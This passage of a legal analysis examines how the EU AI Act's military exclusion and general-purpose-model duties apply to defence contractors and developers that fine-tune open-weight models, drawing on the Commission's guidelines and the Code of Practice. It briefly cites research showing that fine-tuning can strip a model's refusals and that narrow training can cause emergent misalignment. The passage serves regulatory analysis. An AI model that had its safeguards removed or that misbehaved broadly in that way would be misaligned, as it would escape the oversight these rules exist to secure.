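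The other argument concerns the purpose of the exclusion. A planning tool cannot work without its model, so a rule that binds the model also affects the tool. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If it ordered a contractor to recall the derivative in Case 2, the ministry would lose its planning tool even though the tool was outside the Act. Lesser duties could also cause difficulties. The BMVg defends the exclusion by arguing that disclosure duties threaten military secrecy and that documentation and transparency duties could slow the build-up of new capabilities. Those concerns are much the same whether the documents describe a system or a model.

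The BMVg's opinion slightly supports the broad reading, because it makes the exclusion depend on the purpose that a "KI-System/KI-Modell" (AI system or AI model) serves within the ministry. But the same sentence also covers research purposes, for which the Act does exclude models, and the rest of the opinion is almost entirely about systems. The ministry does not appear to have considered whether the difference between systems and models matters.

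Union law already covers part of defence, which weakens the Treaty argument. The Union has a directive on defence procurement (2009/81/EC) and another on transfers of defence products between member states (2009/43/EC). It adopted the transfers directive under its power to regulate the internal market, which is also the main legal basis of the AI Act. The Union can therefore regulate the supply of products to armies, at least in part. Moreover, if the first subparagraph already excluded everything military, the second subparagraph, with its condition of exclusive use, would be redundant.

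The Court's case law on private firms weakens the Treaty argument further. *Privacy International* (C-623/17, 2020) concerned British rules that let the government order telecoms companies to hand customers' communications data to the intelligence agencies in bulk. Britain argued that the rules fell outside the EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications, which excludes activities concerning defence and state security. The Court held that the directive applied because the rules required private companies to process data. A member state cannot make Union law inapplicable merely by acting to protect national security. The directive would not have applied if the state had collected the data itself without imposing duties on the companies.

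This reasoning carries over to a contractor that sells a derivative. Placing a product on the market is a commercial activity, and the duties fall on the supplier and not on the army. In three respects, though, the analogy is weaker:

- The British rules used companies' ordinary civilian business for security purposes, whereas a defence contractor's business is supplying the armed forces.
- The case was about surveillance that affected the rights of the whole population, which gave the Court a strong reason to keep Union law in play.
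- The directive's exclusion did not contain the words "regardless of the type of entity", which appear in Article 2(3).

Vogiatzoglou argues that those added words conflict with the Court's case law, because they exempt private firms, whereas the Court had confined the national security exception to purely governmental activity. If so, a court might eventually narrow the exclusion even for systems, but the judgments do not clearly go that far. The Court was interpreting the limits of an existing directive, and legislators can normally choose to regulate less than the Treaties would allow. *Privacy International* is better used to argue against an unwritten exclusion. If the legislators have not exempted a contractor's model, invoking national security is not enough to exempt it.

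*B. K. v Republika Slovenija* (C-742/19, 2021), in which a Slovenian soldier claimed overtime pay for guard duty, gives the broad reading limited support. The Court held that the Union's working-time rules cover the armed forces in general but do not apply to certain activities, such as actual military operations and operational training. It decided activity by activity whether applying Union law would hinder an essential function of the state, in which case the law could not apply.

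A similar approach would suit defence derivatives. A contractor could be required to keep technical documentation on its model, since this would not prevent military operations. But the first subparagraph of Article 2(3) would be a good reason to refuse an order to recall the model from units in the field. This approach is an inference from the case law, not an established rule, but it takes account of the exclusion's purpose without adding a word that the legislators left out.

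### A derivative on its own and a derivative inside a system

The two readings lead to different results only when every use is military. The table assumes that the contractor is the provider of the derivative, as in Case 2.

| What the contractor supplies | System duties | Model duties, narrow reading | Model duties, broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters alone, to a ministry of defence | None, as there is no system | Yes | No |
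| A planning tool containing the derivative, to the ministry only | No | Yes | No |
| The same tool, to the ministry and the police | Yes, depending on the system's risk category | Yes | Yes |
| Parameters alone, to the ministry and civilian firms | None, as there is no system | Yes | Yes |

The argument that the military exclusion covers models as well as systems is weakest when the contractor delivers only the model's parameters. The ministry may later build one or more planning tools around them, but at delivery there is no system yet, so the model duties could not defeat a system's exclusion. The contractor would have to persuade a court that the word "system" includes a model, although recital 97 expressly distinguishes the two.

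The argument from purpose is stronger when the derivative is supplied inside a planning tool or a weapon. But under recital 97, model duties continue to apply alongside system duties after a provider builds its own model into its own system. The European Commission's AI Act service desk likewise says that an AI agent will typically be a system containing at least one general-purpose model, and that both sets of rules apply. Neither text deals with a system outside the Act, but both treat the model as keeping its own legal status inside a larger product.

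A court could compromise by reading the exclusion to cover a model supplied inside a military system but not one supplied on its own. That reading would be easy to exploit, because a contractor could add a basic chat window to the model, call the result a system and avoid the duties that apply to models, while the ministry would receive the same capabilities.

A contractor that supplies a complete tool can also rely on recital 97, which treats a provider's own model as placed on the market when the provider releases a system that contains it. If the Act does not apply to the system, releasing it arguably does not place the model on the market. This argument is unlikely to help the contractor in Case 2, which has actually supplied the model to the ministry and is therefore a supplier regardless of the recital. It does help the armed force in Case 4, which supplies nothing to anyone. If its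 planning tool is purely military, the tool is outside the Act, and the model can hardly count as placed on the market because the tool contains it.

The same objection applies to the Commission's rule for models that enter the Union inside another firm's product. A foreign contractor whose modified model enters the Union only inside a purely military system therefore has a better defence than one that sells directly to the ministry.

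Some models inside weapons raise no issue under either reading because they are not general-purpose models. If a contractor cuts a model down until it can only sort radar images, for example, the result no longer performs a wide range of tasks. A derivative that can still summarise, translate and write code is still a general-purpose model, even if its user uses it only for questions about artillery.

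Neither reading exempts a base model that its developer offers to everyone, because its supply is not exclusively military even if armed forces use it. The developer in Case 3 faces a similar problem. The Commission treats all versions from the same large pre-training run as one model, so the defence version is part of a model that civilians also use. To benefit even from the broad reading, the developer would have to rely on the words "where and in so far" and persuade a court to treat the military version separately.

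The broad reading would also leave a gap when a military derivative moves into civilian use. For systems, Recital 24 makes the new user responsible for compliance. This works because the Act places duties on users of systems, but for models it places duties only on providers. Suppose a ministry passes an exempt derivative to the police free of charge. The police did not develop the model, the contractor was exempt when it sold it, and the ministry has probably not acted commercially. Nobody would have to document the model or, if it carried systemic risk, assess that risk. If the legislators had meant to exclude military models, they would probably have provided for this case, as they did for systems. The narrow reading avoids the gap because the contractor has had a provider's duties since its first sale.

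### Who defends and who criticises the exclusion

The public debate has mostly been about systems, but much of it applies to models too. Supporters of the exclusion argue that other law is better suited to military AI. *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024), a legal commentary in French, considers the exclusion justified because autonomous weapons need international rather than regional rules. It attributes the exclusion to the Council, whose position the final Act followed, and adds that the Act will still have some effect on defence.

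In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify disputes that military AI escapes governance, pointing to the procurement, certification and operational standards that defence suppliers have to meet in practice. Those standards may well make a weapon more reliable, but they do not necessarily address what the Act requires of a model's provider, such as a copyright policy or an assessment of systemic risk.

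Critics broadly either object to the lack of rules for military AI or worry about its spread into civilian life. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) makes the first criticism, warning that unregulated military systems could greatly increase geopolitical risks. It says the Union is unlikely to add military rules to the Act and proposes a separate European framework that would borrow the Act's risk-based approach.

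Besliu reports several concerns about civilian use of military AI. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX warns that developers may train military systems on data that is secret, biased or collected without consent, and that these systems may fail EU standards when someone repurposes them. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argues that checking a system when it enters civilian use is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developer collected the data and trained the model. The European Defence Fund supports projects such as FaRADAI, an €18 million project on AI for military settings where data are scarce, but no EU institution tracks what happens to the AI after these projects end.

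Keeping models in scope would partly answer Ajanovic's objection. The contractor in Case 2 would have to record how it trained the derivative model and on what data, so those records would exist if the police later acquired the model. The records would not cover the design or testing of the surveillance or targeting system built around it.

Limiting the exclusion to systems would also reduce its commercial value. Vogiatzoglou expects suppliers that serve both public security and national security customers to need at least two kinds of system, one that complies with the Act and one that does not have to. Vogiatzoglou doubts that a separate national security version would be profitable. If the model inside both versions has to meet the same duties, a supplier saves even less by keeping them separate.

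## Systemic-risk duties of a defence modifier, and grounds for contesting them

If the military exclusion covers only systems, the contractor in Case 2 is the provider of a new systemic-risk model. The contractor's duties begin before training is finished, and the most demanding ones cover the whole model, including what the original developer built.

### Notification within two weeks

The contractor must first notify the Commission within the two weeks that Article 52 allows (the European Commission's *Article 52* reproduces the current text). Under the guidelines, this duty applies when the model's cumulative compute passes 10^25 FLOP, or when someone modifies a model with high-impact capabilities and meets the one-third criterion. Case 2 meets both conditions.

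The European Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before a large pre-training run, and the same reasoning applies to a modifier's own training. In Case 2, the two weeks would start when the contractor settled on 6 trillion tokens. If it had planned 4 trillion and decided halfway through to extend the run, the two weeks would start on the day of that decision. The run takes about 34 days on 10,000 processors, so a contractor that waited until training finished would miss the deadline.

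The notification must give the amount of compute that triggered it, to two significant figures, and describe how the contractor estimated it. Paragraph 71 of the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* refers modifiers to paragraph 31 for these details, but they are in paragraph 32. The contractor would do well to report both 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP for the modification and 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP for the finished model. Under the guidelines, it must submit the notification through EU SEND, a secure platform that providers also use for incident reports and requests for reassessment.

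Early notification is hard to reconcile with the definition of a provider, because a contractor that has not yet delivered its model has not placed it on the market. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the Commission had promised to clarify what providers must do during development but offered no significant explanation. A contractor could argue that it has no obligations before delivery. Recital 112 supports the opposite view, because under it providers are expected to know before training ends whether they will pass the threshold. Failure to notify can lead to a fine, so a contractor that intends to sell in the Union should notify early.

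### The inherited presumption

Under paragraph 70, if the base model counts as a systemic-risk model and the modifier becomes the provider of the new version, the Commission presumes that the new version also has high-impact capabilities, without testing it first.

In Case 2 this presumption adds very little. Cumulative compute includes the compute used to train the model the contractor started from, so the derivative was above 10^25 FLOP before the contractor began training. The same is true in Case 1, but that contractor is not the provider of a new model and so has nothing to notify.

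Paragraph 70 of the guidelines matters more when the base model is below 10^25 FLOP and the Commission has designated it as a systemic-risk model. The presumption in Article 51(2) depends only on compute, so if a derivative stays below the threshold, the presumption comes from the guidelines alone, and a contractor could challenge it on that ground. The guidelines are also inconsistent. Paragraph 70 covers every systemic-risk base model, but the footnote on notification covers only those with high-impact capabilities, which leaves out models the Commission designates for their impact instead.

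The original developer may also have persuaded the Commission that the base model poses no systemic risk. Paragraph 70 would then not apply, but the presumption in Article 51(2) would still apply to a derivative above 10^25 FLOP. The contractor could reuse the developer's arguments if it showed that its own training had not undermined them.

### What the duties cover

The contractor's Article 53 duties are limited to the modification. Recital 109 gives the example of adding information about the changes and the new training data to the existing technical documentation. In Case 2, the contractor documents its own training run. Its copyright policy and public summary cover its 6 trillion tokens but not the developer's 15 trillion.

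The Article 55 duties appear to cover the whole resulting model. The April draft, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), said that a modifier's systemic-risk duties were "not limited to the modification" and that the modifier had to assess the modified model anew, using whatever information it could get about the original. The final guidelines omit that passage. They apply recital 109 to the Article 53 duties and then simply require modifiers of systemic-risk models to comply with the systemic-risk duties. It is fairly safe to infer that the Commission still takes the same view.

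A contractor could argue for a narrower duty. Recital 109 refers to the obligations of providers of general-purpose models without distinguishing models with systemic risk from others, and the European Commission writes in its FAQ that obligations for significant modifications are limited to documenting the modification itself. *General-purpose AI models*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, likewise describes the duties as limited to the modification, even when the change raises systemic-risk concerns.

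The wider duty makes more sense, however. Two firms can divide the documentation of a model, since each can describe its own data and methods, but they cannot divide its risks that way. A base model might be capable in chemistry, and a contractor might then train it to plan covert operations. The danger would come from the combination, and neither firm would find it by examining only its own contribution. The Commission's point that the original provider cannot foresee the effect of such a large change would also lose its force if the modifier could ignore everything it had inherited.

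The contractor in Case 2 therefore has to evaluate the whole 400-billion-parameter model, including its behaviour on subjects absent from the military data. The experiments on emergent misalignment are a good reason to test those subjects. The contractor must also protect the derivative's parameters against theft, even though anyone can download the base model, and keep assessing the derivative while it remains in use. The original developer has no express duty to give the contractor its own risk assessment, so the contractor may have to repeat much of that work.

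Incident reporting is harder to apply to military use. For models, the Commission uses the Act's list of serious incidents involving AI systems, which includes deaths, serious harm to health or property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If the derivative misread a grid reference and a shell hit a village, the contractor would seem to have a reportable incident. A strike that went as intended would not be an "incident or malfunctioning" in any ordinary sense, even if people died. The guidelines do not discuss either case.

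### When the modification lifts the model above the threshold

Suppose instead that the base model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and is not a systemic-risk model. A contractor adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 37.5% of the original compute, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25. Paragraph 70 does not apply because there is no systemic-risk status to inherit. But the contractor is the provider of the new model under the one-third criterion. Under Article 51(2), a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, so the contractor must notify the Commission and has the same duties as in Case 2.

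If the base model took more than 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, any modification that uses more than a third of that compute will bring the total above 10^25 FLOP, since 7.5 × 10^24 plus a third of itself is exactly 10^25. With a smaller base model, the contractor has to add a larger share to pass 10^25. A modification of less than a third can also take a model past 10^25, but the final guidelines leave that case open.

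The contractor starts from a worse position than in Case 2, because nobody has had to assess the base model for systemic risk. It also may not realise that it has passed the threshold. Suppose the developer reports 6 × 10^24 FLOP of direct training and the contractor adds 3.2 × 10^24. The total appears to be 9.2 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. But if the developer also spent 10^24 FLOP generating private training text, the cumulative total is 1.02 × 10^25, which is above it. A contractor that expects to finish near the threshold should ask the developer for the cumulative figure.

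### Arguing that the derivative is too narrow

A contractor that proved its derivative was no longer general-purpose could use the exception in paragraph 20 and would have none of the model duties. The April draft applied the point directly to modifiers, giving them provider duties unless the modified model was no longer general-purpose. The final guidelines omit that wording, but the definition in Article 3(63) leads to the same result.

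Arguing that a model is too narrow to count as general-purpose will rarely help the provider of a military language model. The European Commission's examples of narrow models include ones that repair damaged images, play chess or model the weather, and none of them can write freely about different subjects. The April draft included an example more useful to a defence contractor, a model trained only on computer code that might count as narrow despite generating text, but the final version drops it.

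The military fine-tunes that FitzGerald, Park and their colleagues tested kept nearly all their general ability. A filter that refuses civilian questions would not make such a model narrow, because it leaves the model's abilities unchanged. To contest its duties successfully on the ground that the model is narrow, the contractor would have to remove general abilities from the parameters and show by testing that they were gone, and few armed forces would want to buy the resulting model.

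### Arguing that the derivative lacks high-impact capabilities

Article 52(2) lets a provider argue in its notification that the model exceptionally does not present systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The most direct argument is that the model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models.

The contractor bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must manifestly call the presumption into question. The Commission wants actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises providers to add anything else that bears on capability, such as the architecture, the number of parameters, the training methods and the tools the model is expected to use. It also considers how far the compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the derivative in Case 2 used five times that amount (5.0 × 10^25).

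The contractor's best argument is that the base model is old, because the Commission compares the derivative with the most advanced models at the time of notification. A derivative of an open-weight model that is more than a year old may be far behind them, however much compute was used to train it. But if the base model still counts as a systemic-risk model, the contractor must explain why 40% more training has not kept the derivative in the same class. The contractor could answer that the developer never contested the base model's classification and that the base model would no longer qualify either.

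Military ability complicates this comparison. EdgeRunner 20B, a small fine-tune, did about as well as GPT-5 on several military tests. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities without specifying which abilities count. A contractor that submitted only general benchmarks would leave out the abilities it had spent most of its money on. If the AI Office knew the derivative was meant for military planning, it would probably ask about those abilities.

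Submitting arguments does not suspend the contractor's systemic-risk duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties have applied since the model first met the condition. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send a draft decision and hear the contractor, which also has a right of access to the file. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the contractor, not retroactively. The contractor must then notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision if the original information was seriously incomplete or misleading.

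### Whether a closed deployment is a characteristic of the model

A contractor might accept that its derivative is highly capable but argue that it cannot cause harm across the Union, because it runs on one ministry's servers with no outside connection and no other firm builds on it. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be able to spread along the value chain, and the contractor could add that a model with one customer has almost no value chain.

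The guidelines leave some room for arguments of this kind. When a provider says its highly capable model presents no systemic risk, paragraph 40 rules out only one ground: mitigations that the provider has implemented or plans to implement. The European Commission also accepts in its FAQ that a provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk "for other reasons", but gives no example of a reason that would succeed.

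A closed deployment looks much more like a mitigation than a characteristic of the model. The parameters would be exactly the same if the contractor published them the next day, and only a contract, a security policy and the lack of a network connection keep the model on the ministry's servers. The contractor also has to protect the parameters under Article 55, and it would be odd if a measure that helps to fulfil that duty also removed it. By contrast, if a model had never learned a dangerous skill, the lack of that skill would be a characteristic, because it would persist wherever someone ran the model.

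The contractor can reasonably reply that the number of customers reflects the market it made the product for, and is not a safeguard it added to make a risky product acceptable. Legislators also treated distribution as relevant to classification, since Annex XIII's designation criteria include a model's reach and number of users.

The definition of systemic risk raises two difficulties for that reply. A risk can have a significant impact on the Union market through foreseeable harm to public security as well as through reach, and a model for planning military operations could cause such harm with a single user. The definition also refers to risks that *can* spread, which includes the possibility that someone steals the parameters or the ministry later passes them on. The AI Office would therefore have good grounds to reject the argument.

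The closed network still helps the contractor, because paragraph 40 lets a provider count its mitigations towards the risk mitigation that Article 55 requires. A contractor that can show strict access controls, a small number of trained users and no outside connection may need fewer additional safeguards than a company that offers a public chatbot, but it has to justify this in its risk assessment.

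### Designation by the Commission

A derivative below 10^25 FLOP can also end up in the upper tier. If a contractor doubles the training compute of a 10^24 FLOP model, mostly with weapons-engineering data, it becomes the provider of a model at a fifth of the Article 51(2) threshold and has only the lower-tier duties. The Commission could still designate the model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office.

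The criteria for designation in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the data, the compute, benchmark results and the number of users. The annex presumes a high impact through reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model. A derivative with one military customer is far below that figure, so closed deployment is a more promising argument against designation than against the compute presumption. The argument is not conclusive, because the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities alone.

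After such a designation, the duties begin when the Commission informs the provider. The provider can request a reassessment no earlier than six months after the decision, and must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since then. A contractor that changed nothing in that time would have few new reasons to give unless the most advanced models had become much more capable than its own.

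The Commission can also designate a model because its provider failed to notify the Commission about it. The duties then run from the moment the model met the condition, so a contractor that fails to notify does not delay them and may also be fined. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models. Article 52(6) protects intellectual property and trade secrets in that list but does not mention military secrecy, which could be awkward for a contractor whose derivative is secret.

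### Derivatives of models released before August 2025

Many open-weight models, unlike the base model in the four cases, are old enough to qualify for the later deadline of 2 August 2027. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) confirms that the 2026 amendments left this deadline in place. A contractor's new derivative does not qualify for it, because new models must comply "from day one" (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, 2025).

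This can put the duties in the wrong order. A contractor that delivers a heavily trained derivative in early 2027 may have to assess the whole model for systemic risk months before the developer must finish assessing the base, and the developer may not yet have prepared the documentation that would help. The presumption still applies to the derivative despite the developer's later deadline, because the derivative's cumulative compute is above 10^25 FLOP whether or not the developer has notified the Commission of the base model.

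The European Commission does not require providers of older models to retrain them or make them unlearn material where this is impossible for past actions or would be a disproportionate burden. This concession does not cover a contractor that modifies their models, but the contractor needs it less because its copyright policy and training summary cover only the data it used itself.

### Derivatives below the threshold

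The contractor in Case 1 normally has none of these duties, so it need not document its training data, test for systemic risk or tell the AI Office that the derivative exists. CMS describes a firm in this position as solely the provider of an AI system, and the Act does not apply to that system if it is exclusively military. CMS recommends that such firms record why their changes fall below the threshold. For Case 1, this record would take about a page.

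Only the original developer's duties for the base model then remain. Orrick notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for a small modification, and reads this as implicitly leaving responsibility with the original provider. Yet the Act does not require modifiers to give that provider any information. The developer in Case 1 released its model's parameters for anyone to download and may never learn that a contractor trained them on military text, so it matters how much of this the developer should have foreseen.

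The armed force in Case 4 has probably not placed its model on the market, even if it trained the model heavily. Under CERRE's reading of recital 97, the force would still have duties. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives this reading some support, because it limits the exemption for a provider's own internal use to models without systemic risk.

The table shows the model duties for each derivative. It assumes that only armed forces use the derivative and that no one successfully contests its classification. In every case, the original developer keeps both tiers of duties for the base model.

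| Case | The exclusion covers only systems | The exclusion also covers models |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contractor, light fine-tune | None, unless the AI Office shows a significant change despite the low compute | None |
| 2. Contractor, 40% of original compute | Notification, Article 55 duties for the whole model, Article 53 duties for the modification | None |
| 3. Original developer's own defence version | Developer's existing duties in both tiers extend to this version | Probably the same, because the version is part of a model that civilians also use |
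| 4a. Armed force, light fine-tune, in-house | None, unless it has placed the model on the market and the AI Office shows a significant change | None |
| 4b. Armed force, more than a third of original compute, in-house | Probably none, as it supplies the model to nobody; if the AI Office disagrees, the same as Case 2 | None |

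## What the original provider must assess about military fine-tuning

The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks in Article 55(1)(b) of the AI Act covers risks from a model's development, release and use. The provision does not mention modification, but its wording is broad enough to cover risks that arise when others modify the model. A developer that publishes its model's parameters lets anyone fine-tune them, so harm from a fine-tuned version can stem from the original release. People who run that version are also, in an ordinary sense, using the original model.

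In Article 3(65)'s definition of systemic risk, "reasonably foreseeable" describes negative effects, not modifications. The developer of the base model in the four cases therefore has to consider any danger to public security that it can foresee from fine-tuning, even if it does not know that a particular contractor exists. Military fine-tuning does not in itself create a systemic risk, even when the developer knows about it. Fine-tuning on maintenance manuals, for example, probably has no effect that is serious or widespread enough.

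The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" only for AI systems and does not define foreseeability for models. The definition, in Article 3(13) as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers uses outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. General-purpose models have no single intended purpose, so the definition does not fit them exactly. It still suggests that a developer cannot call a use unforeseeable merely because the model's licence forbids it.

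The 2026 amendments ban AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. If a system is not intended for this, its provider breaks the ban only if the system lacks adequate safeguards and such output is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification". Articles 3(65) and 55 have no such limit on modification, which suggests that effects appearing only after fine-tuning can count under them. This contrast is only moderately strong evidence, because the ban concerns systems rather than models and the legislators did not reopen the older definition in Article 3(65).

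*Recital 110*, on the European Commission's AI Act service desk, lists conditions of misuse, the developer's release strategy and the potential to remove guardrails among the factors that affect systemic risk. All three matter for an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads it can try to train away its refusals.

### Whether smaller modifications stay in the developer's assessment

In paragraph 65, the European Commission argues that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effect of a modification above the one-third threshold. This suggests that the original provider's assessment still covers smaller modifications.

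This doesn't follow logically, because the effects of small modifications may be unforeseeable too. But the inference has other support. The Commission explains that the duty moves to the modifier because the effects of large modifications can't be foreseen, and where the duty doesn't move, only the original provider has one. The Code of Practice also calls for developers to make their safeguards robust against fine-tuning attacks, which would make little sense if they didn't have to assess other people's fine-tuning.

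The inference is weakest when a small modification has a surprising effect. Few developers would have predicted emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes broad misbehaviour. Now that researchers have published results on it, a developer can reasonably assess the general possibility, but cannot foresee which models it will affect or how badly.

A large modification can also be quite predictable. Suppose the developer joins the project in Case 2 as a technical partner. The contractor runs the training and keeps the parameters, but the developer sees the data plan, advises on the method and receives interim test results. The Commission's assumption in paragraph 65 is then factually wrong.

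The contractor is still the provider of the derivative, because the test in paragraph 62 depends on how much the model changes, not on what anyone foresaw. But the developer should not rely on paragraph 65 to leave the project out of its own assessment. Whether an effect is reasonably foreseeable under the Act depends on what the developer knows or should know, and non-binding guidelines cannot change that. The sensible arrangement is for the contractor to assess the derivative and share its results, while the developer records how the project affects the risks it has already identified. If the developer does the training itself, the result is another version of its own model, and it must assess that version in full.

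An armed force that heavily retrains a model in-house, as in Case 4b, probably has no model duties because it supplies the derivative to nobody. If paragraph 65 also relieved the original developer of responsibility for the change, no one would have to assess it. The better reading is that the paragraph explains why a modifier takes on duties, and that it does not release the developer when no modifier takes them on. In practice, a developer that knows nothing about a secret derivative can do little more than treat heavy military retraining as a possibility and estimate what it might achieve.

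### Which military risks the Code covers

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer can do this assessment. Developers that sign the Code ("signatories") commit, at a minimum, to a full assessment before they place a model on the market. The developer in the four cases would therefore have to consider military fine-tuning before the contractor in Case 1 downloaded the model.

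Under Measure 2.1, the developer begins by identifying risks in two ways. It must always include four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The original provider must also compile its own list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and determine which are systemic.

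Military fine-tuning could affect all four of the Code's specified risks. A model trained for offensive cyber operations might help criminals attack a hospital, and one trained on psychological operations might become better at manipulating civilians. Conventional weapons are not among the specified risks, so the Code does not automatically require a developer to test whether its model can help plan an artillery strike or design a drone.

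Appendix 1.3.1 is slightly broader. Its list of capabilities that may be sources of systemic risk includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities "and other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities". "Other such" could mean any weapon or only weapons of comparable destructive power. The appendix also lists long-term planning, autonomous operation and control of physical systems, all of which an army might want to improve. These are capabilities to consider when looking for risks, but their presence does not by itself make a risk systemic.

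A risk from conventional weapons therefore has to qualify through the developer's own list and meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. One ministry's artillery tool would be unlikely to meet that definition, because the risk must be able to spread at scale. A cheap, repeatable method of making a public model plan attacks competently is more likely to qualify, because anyone could copy it. For the original developer, the systemic danger usually comes more from what other people could do with the same method than from what the ministry does with its modified model.

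The chairs who led the drafting favour a narrow scope. In a statement published with the *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They want the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. On that view, the developer of an ageing open-weight model could leave out of its assessment military uses that many other models support equally well. The statement isn't part of the Code, but the chairs' view fits the definition in Article 3(65).

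Measure 2.2 requires scenarios for each identified risk and leaves their number and detail to the developer's judgement. For military fine-tuning, a useful scenario would specify who changes the model, what they train it on, what the modified model can do and how the harm reaches people in the Union. For example, a contractor might train the model to find flaws in an enemy's power grid, and a criminal group might steal the parameters and use them against a European grid operator.

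### Testing, safety margins and safeguards

A developer that tests only its released model may miss what the model can do after fine-tuning. Appendix 3.2 of the Code of Practice addresses this through "elicitation", which means technical work to bring out a model's full abilities during testing. It names fine-tuning as one method. The developer must be at least as capable at elicitation as the actors who misuse the model in its scenarios. If a scenario involves a well-funded group with machine-learning engineers, testing the model with a few cleverly worded prompts is not adequate.

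The developer's tests must also match the expected context of use. This includes the ways people already build similar models into AI systems, if the developer knows of them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model. For example, a developer that knows an army uses a rival's model in a planning tool, with maps and access to a document library, should test its own model with comparable tools unless it can rule out that use.

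A civilian developer can do only limited testing because it will not have an army's classified test questions. Measure 3.2 lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" as an acceptable method. The developer could write questions from public field manuals, or ask a defence laboratory to run a secret test and report only the score. Under Appendix 3.4, at least 20 business days is suitable for testing most systemic risks, and testers get access to the model version with the fewest safeguards.

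Under Measure 4.1, the developer decides whether the measured risk is acceptable. It defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and leaves a safety margin. The margin must allow for later improvements in capability, tests that understated the model's abilities, and people getting round the safeguards. For example, a developer might set its danger level at 70% on a test of offensive cyber skill. If the released model scores 55% and the developer's own fine-tuned version scores 66%, the relevant margin is 4 points rather than 15, and the developer must judge whether an outsider with better data could close it.

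For an open-weight model, the margin has to last after release, because the developer cannot recall every downloaded copy or add a filter when it discovers a problem, as it could if it served the model only through an API. If the risk is not acceptable, the options under Measure 4.2 include restricting the licence, adding safeguards or withholding the model from the market. Most of these are far more effective before release.

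Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", gives fine-tuning attacks as an example, and requires the developer to take its release strategy into account. Appendix 3.3 requires tests of particular safeguards' robustness to the extent that the developer relies on them. EdgeRunner AI's work on refusals shows that a modifier can remove most of them with little loss of the model's other abilities. The developer in the four cases should therefore give its model's refusals little or no weight when it assesses what a determined modifier could do.

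Other safeguards may survive longer. The developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, so that a modifier has to supply the missing knowledge. It can also delay releasing the parameters, offer the model only to vetted users through an API, and monitor their use. A contractor could still add ordinary military knowledge, but these safeguards don't need to prevent that, because such knowledge is not in itself a systemic risk.

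### Monitoring and later updates

Once the model is on the market, Measure 3.5 requires the developer to gather information about its capabilities and effects. Suggested methods include monitoring software repositories and public forums, talking to affected groups and collecting reports of licence breaches. The developer must also give independent outside evaluators adequate free access to the model's most capable version and the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one the developer has already assessed.

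These methods will reveal little about the derivative in Case 1 if the ministry runs it on a closed network. Monitoring can still find published research, public copies of military fine-tunes and incidents that reach the press. Measure 9.1 also requires the developer to help downstream modifiers report serious incidents by telling them about any direct reporting channels.

The developer records its assessment in a Model Report for the AI Office. Under Measure 7.6, it must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for treating the risks as acceptable. Such grounds include a material change in how people use the model or in the systems they build around it, a change in the model's capabilities through further training, and a serious incident involving a similar model.

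A single light fine-tune for one ministry would rarely require the original provider to update its assessment. If the provider had assumed that nobody would use the model to plan military operations, and several armies then did so, it would have to revisit any conclusion that depended on that assumption. A published method that sharply increased the model's cyber skills would also justify an update, even if only one researcher had tried it.

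The timing is stricter in Case 3, where the developer makes the defence version itself. If the developer's own deliberate change triggers an update, it must complete both the new assessment and the revised report before it supplies the changed version. For changes made by others, the Code requires an update only within a reasonable time after the developer learns of the grounds for it.

### How much military use the duty covers

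The duty can be read in at least three ways. On the broadest reading, the developer must assess all foreseeable military fine-tuning. Article 55(1)(b) refers to "possible" systemic risks from a model's use and excludes no group of users, and signatories of the Code of Practice accept both a precautionary approach and an interpretation guided by the aim of reducing systemic risk. A developer would also struggle to predict which military projects will be harmless.

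This reading mistakenly treats military purpose as the trigger for an assessment, when the Act's trigger is systemic risk. The provider would have to assess a military fine-tune that translates spare-parts catalogues, but not one that does the same work for an airline. The Code also requires effort in proportion to the risk.

The developer has to consider military fine-tuning even though Article 2(3) takes military AI out of the Act. This holds even if the exclusion covers models, because the developer offers its base model to everyone.

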